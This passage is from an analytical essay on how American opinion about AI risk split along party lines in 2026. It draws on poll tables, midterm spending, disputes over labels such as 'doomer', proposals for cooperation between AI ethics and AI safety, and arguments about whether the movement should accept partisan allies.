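| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives went from 3 points more worried than liberals to 17 points less worried. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservative opinion barely moved. The party gap on climate change likewise widened mainly because Democrats became more worried. Trump's campaign can't explain the shift on AI, because he made his "hoax" remarks on 14 September and YouGov published its results the next day. Even if a few people answered after hearing him, they could not have produced a shift this large.

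Party politics may still have contributed before September. By then Trump had spent more than a year and a half promoting AI, with technology investors among his advisers, and liberals who distrusted both may have come to distrust AI too. But liberals may also have been reacting to AI itself, which had become far more capable since 2023. That would not by itself explain why conservatives, who saw the same progress, did not change their minds. Reassurance from leaders they trusted may have offset the alarming news.

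By April 2026, an earlier study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, had found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on Americans' overall concern about AI. Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination, but a statistical model based on demographic traits explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. The division may have opened between spring and September, or it may have already existed but not shown up in the earlier results, because Clearer Thinking combined 16 worries, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, while YouGov asked about one.

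### What voters said after the attacks

Several organisations polled Americans in the three weeks after Trump's remarks. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after he spoke. Respondents chose safety, innovation or "not sure" in answer to "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) measured how serious people thought the risks were. In a survey for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 2,140 adults said whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026) summarises that survey in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters about regulation.

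| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | Supports stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |

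The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Democrats and Republicans differed most on whether the risks were "very serious", a phrase that separates alarmed people from those who are merely concerned. They differed least when choosing between safety and innovation, where "safety" is broad enough that voters with different fears could all choose it. Because the questions differed, the four rows cannot show that the gap grew in late September and then began to shrink.

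On every question except YouGov's, more than half of Republicans took the more cautious position. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults called human control of AI an important goal for the government, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to do so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the parties differed more over other goals. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about harm to the environment. Trump's two favourite arguments, growth and China, therefore already persuaded his voters more than they persuaded other people.

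Wording also affects polls of the whole public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). When the same people had to choose between developing AI safely and keeping America ahead of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose keeping America ahead.

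Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, the danger that doomers talk about. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Whether Republicans followed Trump

Republicans were less likely to approve of Trump's AI policy than of his presidency overall. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. It also found that 42% of Republicans thought Trump cared more about innovation than safety, although 73% put safety first themselves. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, according to a Chinese-language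 account, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

These figures show that many Republicans disagreed with Trump, but his remarks may still have had an effect, because even more might have rejected his position if he had said nothing. Measuring an effect would require asking the same question before and after 14 September and reporting the results by party. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, comes closest to this. It asked people whether they viewed AI favourably or unfavourably, and subtracted the unfavourable share from the favourable share.

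| Net view of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |
| All Americans | – | −9 | +1 |

Republicans' opinion of AI improved by 16 points in a month, possibly because they listened to Trump, but this only returned it to its level of the previous December. They may have been frightened by a month of alarming news and then calmed down when the coverage changed. Other Americans also grew more favourable. The whole public's net view rose by 10 points, and Republicans would have had to make up more than 60% of the sample to cause that rise alone. The improvement also doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans worried less about risk, since a person can like using AI and still think it might escape control.

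Other evidence suggests that the campaign did not reduce worry among the public overall. Forlini points to a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and thinks that feeling against AI grew after the attacks began. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the margin of error was 3 points. Republicans could also have become calmer while Democrats became more alarmed, which a national total would not show.

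Many voters may never have received the cue. In Navigator's October survey, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei, whom Trump's allies had chosen as the face of doomerism, while 6% viewed him favourably and 12% unfavourably. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The questions differ, since someone can follow a story without remembering a name, but more voters seem to have heard that companies were worried about AI than heard who was supposed to be behind the worry.

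Remarks that reach a small audience have a small effect on overall opinion, which polls can easily miss. Suppose 40% of Republicans heard Trump's remarks and one in ten of those stopped worrying. The share of all Republicans who were worried would fall by 4 points. If two polls each sampled 800 Republicans, their results would have to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Trump could therefore have changed the minds of more than a million people without a detectable shift in any of these polls.

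A researcher could look for the effect by interviewing the same people repeatedly. If Trump's cue persuaded Republicans, those who heard it should have become less worried than those who didn't. Democrats who heard it should have become more worried than other Democrats if they reacted against it. The researcher would also need to know what each group thought before the cue, because people who follow Trump closely probably already agreed with him more.

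### Neither party owns the issue

Voters had not decided which party to trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who was frustrated that Trump would not regulate AI, told the Associated Press that she didn't expect Democrats to do a better job.

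Navigator found a larger Democratic lead on AI, 32% to 23%, but 44% of respondents chose neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. The difference suggests that most people were not yet simply following their party's view on AI.

Trump's ratings on AI were poor in every poll, though they varied with the answer options that pollsters offered. His approval was 19% in *Trump and AI*, where many people said they were unsure, and 31% in the AP-NORC survey, where hardly anyone did. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports 26% approval among registered voters in November. The differences could come entirely from the wording and from the people asked, so these three totals alone are not evidence that his rating rose and then fell.

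### Republicans who disagreed with the president

Republican politicians also took conflicting positions on regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate considered a clause in Trump's budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed removing it, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. That September another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing that developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before releasing them. The tests would cover dangers including loss of control. When Trump tried again to limit state rules at the end of 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, kept promoting his own.

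Steve Bannon, one of Trump's closest allies outside government, called for federal action on AI in September 2026, as did Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. Republicans worried about AI therefore had support on their own side, which Republicans worried about climate change have seldom had. This may help explain why so many Republicans still wanted stricter rules in October, but Hawley and Bannon may instead have been responding to what their voters already thought.

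By early October, Congress had not passed any bill to regulate AI, although 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted stricter rules. The House of Representatives was in recess until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Voters in the two parties may also have wanted different rules, since 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans in the same poll wanted to limit the construction of data centers.

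### The midterm elections

The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the elections, and journalists labelled the money "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". The best-known "pro-innovation" group, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. On the "pro-safety" side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides were willing to help politicians from either party, so the labels did not match party lines.

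Democrats won the midterms in a national swing against Trump's party, but their victory is not good evidence of what voters thought about AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters had many other reasons to be unhappy with Trump. Even those who were thinking about AI may have been worried about electricity bills or a noisy data center rather than extinction.

The national swing towards Democrats also makes it hard to judge what the money achieved. If a "pro-safety" group backed ten Democrats in close races and eight won, but eight of ten similar Democrats also won without its support, the group made no visible difference. Donors also like to back candidates who are already likely to win. Primaries offer a better comparison, because a national swing cannot favour one Democrat over another. But few people vote in them, and those who do follow politics more closely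 than the voters who had never heard of Dario Amodei.

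## What has been tried to reduce the harm done by labels

Any replacement for factional labels has to compete with their usefulness. "Doomer" fits in a headline more easily than "someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe". Labels also help people organise, because a common name makes it easier for those who share a concern to find one another and for donors to find them.

Some labels identify a real network or interest. According to Gage, the Leading the Future network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A voter who saw only those two names could not have known that the groups shared donors, but the label "Tech Right" gives a good idea of who was paying. *AI Risks* (2023) makes a similar case for naming factions. It warns that factions often promote their own views without acknowledging others, so lawmakers who miss the "subtext" may misjudge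 the consequences.

This defence works best for labels that readers can check against donations, membership or employment. It works less well for "doomer", which implies a network without identifying its members.

### The case against "doomer"

The Effective Altruism Forum post that objects to "doomer" argues that the word turns a forecast into an identity, so that people who disagree with the forecast start to look like an opposing group. The post draws on an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity.

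The post's author had assumed that "doomer" meant someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, but people at a party defined it in several other ways. The author is less worried about "rationalist", because people chose that name for themselves and because it describes membership in a community, which changes less often than a forecast should.

One reader replied that social media was the real cause, because people there write for followers who already agree with them and would form tribes whatever words they used. If the reader is right, discussions on sites without followers should stay fairly open even when people say "doomer", whereas the author's view implies that the word should do damage there too. Neither the reader nor the author offered data.

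### Finding another word

The post suggested "AI pessimist" for people who think a bad outcome is likely, and "AI concerned" for those who think it possible enough to worry about. One reader objected that Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of people who fear extinction, so "AI pessimist" would group them with their opponents. Another offered to stop saying "doomer" once the people it refers to agreed on a name, but predicted that people with other aims would then adopt the new name, as Yudkowsky thought they had done with "AI safety".

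A new name can also acquire the old one's reputation, a process Steven Pinker calls the "euphemism treadmill". People replace an unpleasant word with a polite one, which becomes unpleasant too because their feelings about its subject haven't changed. If investors think doomers are foolish, they can say "AI pessimist" in the same tone. A new name can remove only the associations that came from the old word itself, such as the gloomy cartoon character that "doomer" brings to mind.

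Some people have proposed replacing the term "AI safety" with "AI security". A reader commenting on an essay by Leicht argued that "safety" raises the moral question of what harm we might do to others, whereas governments care more about the strategic question raised by "security", which is what harm others might do to us. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias. That may reassure conservatives who associate "safety" with censorship, but it also gives AI ethics researchers a reason to think the institute's work is not for them.

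### Describing opinions instead of camps

Bristow and colleagues propose replacing the two camps of AI ethics and AI safety with many separate questions. These include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and how much control people have over the direction of technology. A journalist who took this approach would write that an engineer puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and wants mandatory testing, without giving him a label. Even five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and two labels can accurately describe only two of them.

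Bristow and colleagues want to prevent "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions line up into mutually exclusive groups. When opinions are less sorted, more people agree with each side about something. These people can act as "surprising validators" by openly agreeing with opponents or criticising allies. For example, an AI ethics researcher might acknowledge that some recent progress in AI is real, or an AI safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss harms short of extinction. Kahan's HPV vaccine experiment, in which unexpected advocates narrowed disagreement, gives this idea some support.

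Asking separate questions won't necessarily make the camps disappear. Field asked experts about many separate claims and still found two clusters. Full descriptions also take up more space than labels. The post against "doomer" counts this as an advantage, because a longer phrase discourages people from discussing other people instead of arguments, but editors with limited space may disagree.

A newspaper could test this approach by giving some readers an article that uses labels and others the same article with descriptions of each person's opinions instead. It could then ask both groups what those people probably think about questions the article did not cover. If labels mislead, the readers who saw them should make more mistakes or be more confident in their wrong answers.

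### The "missing quadrant"

Another approach is to add a category for people whom the existing ones leave out. On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and described its position with a two-by-two chart. The axes show how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take bottlenecks, such as regulation and how slowly organisations change.

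Kapoor and colleagues call people who take AI's potential seriously, but not the bottlenecks, "technological determinists". They include many heads of AI companies but also some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's progress. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

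Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. A determinist might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone in the opposite quadrant might reply that AI could speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials would still take years. For STABL, the question would be whether trials could run faster.

The chart separates two questions that the usual labels combine, but its categories are not neutral. Few people would call themselves technological determinists. Someone may want to slow AI down because she takes bottlenecks very seriously, knowing that laws and hospitals change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues also put themselves in the only quadrant for people who take everything seriously.

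They argue that too little thinking in their own quadrant "has led to polarization", but they offer no evidence for this. Polarization could instead have caused the lack of thinking there, since people between two hostile camps may leave the debate or choose a side.

The reception of Narayanan and Kapoor's previous category, "normal technology", suggests that a new category can become another side in the debate. They presented their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, as an alternative to both utopian and dystopian visions. Prospect set it against the warnings of "AI prophets" such as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The critic oliviahelens then defined her position by rejecting theirs in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why the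 essay is popular, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

The name also caused misunderstandings. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were explaining in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. More than a year later, Watters still took "normal technology" to mean another in a line of "mainstream and mundane technologies" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Watters, who writes about technology in education, also rejects the doomers. She thinks that they exaggerate what AI can do and that the phrase "normal technology" makes its progress sound inevitable.

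Justen did not count Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters as a tribe because they had no conferences or lobbyists. They now have a research organisation and a newsletter, and STABL wants to make room for more organisations like it. STABL also plans to work with groups in other quadrants, which could stop it from becoming a closed camp, but the announcement was less than a month ago, so it is too early to tell.

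### Joint work between AI ethics and AI safety

Both bibliometric studies of the gap between AI ethics and AI safety recommend more collaboration. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks and conferences, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with problems that researchers in both fields already study. They call their approach "critical bridging" and compare it with three other ways of handling the conflict:

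- In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks and drives newcomers away.
- In disengagement, researchers avoid the dispute. This can reduce friction for a while, but it leaves the disagreements unexamined.
- In compartmentalized coexistence, they share a conference or divide up a project but never discuss how the parts fit together.

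Critical bridging requires researchers to say where they disagree and still work together. They might jointly test an AI system for biased decisions and loss of control, or hold a debate to identify the points they cannot settle. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to start with shared problems because researchers can work on fixing an unreliable benchmark without first agreeing about future generations. The two expect this work to lead to friendlier relations.

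AI ethicists and AI safety researchers have already done some joint work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name combines the two labels. Bristow and colleagues list open letters that drew support from both fields, including one in favor of covering general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act and another in favor of legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. *The current AI strategic landscape* reports signs that AI ethicists are taking up safety concerns and that AI safety researchers are paying more attention to social problems. These examples show that cooperation is possible, but not that it has made the fields less hostile, since people who sign a joint letter may have been willing to cooperate all along.

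In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht was encouraged by the cooperation he saw between camps at The Curve, an AI conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, but thought it had to extend beyond the event. A funder could test whether joint work has a lasting effect by offering grants to teams with members from different camps and choosing among equally good applications by lottery. If the winners were still working with people from other camps three years later and the losers weren't, the grants would probably be the reason.

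Some researchers don't want AI ethics and AI safety to work together. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some critics reject the idea that both sides have something of value. Others in AI ethics would cooperate if AI safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Some people in effective altruism advise AI safety groups neither to join AI ethics nor to oppose it, because many Americans see it as left-wing.

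### A test of 25 ways to reduce hostility

The best evidence on reducing hostility between groups comes from American party politics. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues invited researchers and campaigners to suggest short online treatments. They received 252 suggestions from 17 countries and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans.

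In one study of animosity between supporters of rival political parties, 23 of 25 treatments reduced it. To measure animosity, researchers asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party and to divide 50 cents with one of its supporters. The control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. On the warmth rating, the average improvement was equal to about eight years of the recent rise in animosity.

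| What participants saw or did | Change in animosity, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Watched people with opposing politics get on well | −10.5 |
| Read that most people in both parties are tired of political conflict | −10.2 |
| Read that Democrats and Republicans share an American identity | −9.2 |
| Watched people from varied backgrounds talk about themselves | −9.0 |
| Learned how much the parties' views on policy overlap | −3.4 |
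| Read how suffering had shaped opponents' views | −2.1 |
| Read that their own party dominates American politics | No clear effect |

The effects faded quickly. Voelkel and colleagues tested ten of the treatments again about two weeks later, including the seven strongest. Six still reduced animosity. On average, the effects were about a third of their original size.

Reducing dislike also did not reliably improve other attitudes. People who read that most Americans were tired of conflict became more willing to support undemocratic practices by their own party. Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners who work on polarization to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how closely dislike and support for undemocratic practices would move together. Their errors are a reason for people in the AI debate to be wary of relying on intuition about which remedies will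 work.

### What carries over to experts

None of the treatments dealt with AI, and the participants were ordinary partisans from an online panel. AI experts know more about the subject, and some of their careers depend on their views, so the percentages can't be applied to them. The ranking of the treatments is more useful. Seeing likeable opponents reduced hostility much more than learning about shared policies did. Lists of what AI ethics and AI safety have in common may therefore do less to reduce dislike than a few days of working together.

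Voelkel and colleagues think lasting change probably requires repeated treatments or changes to institutions. These would be difficult to arrange for millions of voters but easier for AI researchers, many of whom attend the same few conferences. The organisers could put people from both fields on every panel and reviewing committee.

Friendlier experts won't necessarily agree. The forecasters who argued about AI risk for eight weeks mostly liked their opponents but hardly changed their estimates. It matters more whether friendlier experts would judge each other's evidence more fairly. In the study by Voelkel and colleagues, treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce bias in judging politically charged facts, but only five of the 25 had a statistically significant effect on that bias. Experts may therefore also need other remedies, such as agreeing on a test before they know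 its result.

Some hostility may also be justified. Tech Policy Press' *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy* points out that people naturally dislike a group that wants to take away their right to vote. Similarly, a researcher who has documented a company's mistreatment of workers need not like its executives, as long as she checks their claims fairly.

### Whether to accept partisan allies

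People worried about AI disagree about whether partisan support would help them or turn half the country against them. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a November post on the online forum LessWrong, argues for accepting partisan support. In its view, a politician who takes up a popular cause becomes more popular without making the cause less popular. The post's examples include Trump, who retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because they were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders attacked Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing users shared his post with comments such as "Bernie sucks, but this is based", meaning they agreed with him.

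Allies could also help protect the AI safety movement. In *The devil you know*, Leicht argues that David Sacks could attack effective altruists safely because there were none in the Republican Party, and no senator belonged to the AI safety movement. Attacks on the movement would be politically riskier if powerful Republicans identified with it.

Another LessWrong post, *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), goes further and argues that the movement should adopt the message and tactics of the populist left. The writer managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a group that Gage counts among the AI Populists. The writer expects all AI companies, including Anthropic, to resist any rule that would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, because it would also reduce their profits. Gage reports that all five candidates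 Guardrails Alliance opposed in 2026 lost, but five races are too few to show that the group's message was the reason.

The strongest case for caution is in *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, warns Congress, and then keeps posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay tells AI safety groups to avoid every political cause they don't need, but not to avoid politics altogether, which would be impossible for anyone who wants new laws and treaties.

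The essay cites climate change as a warning. Campaigners appealed to concern for everyone's children, but the issue still became partisan, partly because the proposed remedies resembled what the left already wanted. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" and proposes three rules. Organisations should be formally nonpartisan, people who speak for the movement should keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement should seek champions on both left and right.

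One reader objected that avoiding the left had already done harm. If people worried about AI had belonged to the left, this reader argued, they would have been more suspicious of the profit motive and fewer would have joined AI companies. Another replied that many people on the left consider AI a scam and so reject the movement's basic premise. Kagan-Kans (2026) likewise finds in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the left has refused to take AI seriously, though Sanders is a prominent exception.

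Leicht objects more broadly in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warning that advocates who create a popular movement may be unable to control it and that its members might want very different things. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents protesting against a data center and researchers worried about superintelligence.

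The evidence on partisan allies is mixed. Nicholson's finding that opposing leaders can repel voters is a reason to be cautious about such allies, as is the history of climate change. But most Republicans still wanted stricter rules for AI after Sanders had called for federal action. This suggests that one left-wing supporter does not ruin a popular cause, though Steve Bannon's support may have helped. Researchers could separate the effects of left-wing and right-wing support by describing the same AI bill to different voters as a proposal from Sanders, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, from both or from neither.

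The two pieces in this dispute agree on more than their titles suggest. The post in favour of partisan allies also recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, and the essay against taking up a second cause calls for champions in both parties. An organisation could follow both by accepting help from Sanders and Hawley on an AI bill while staying silent about everything else they support.

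The choice is harder when only one party offers help, and it then depends partly on how soon the danger will arrive. The party divide over climate change took decades to reach its present size. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may accept the risk of a similar divide to get a law passed quickly, while someone who expects to need new laws from many future Congresses has more to lose from one.
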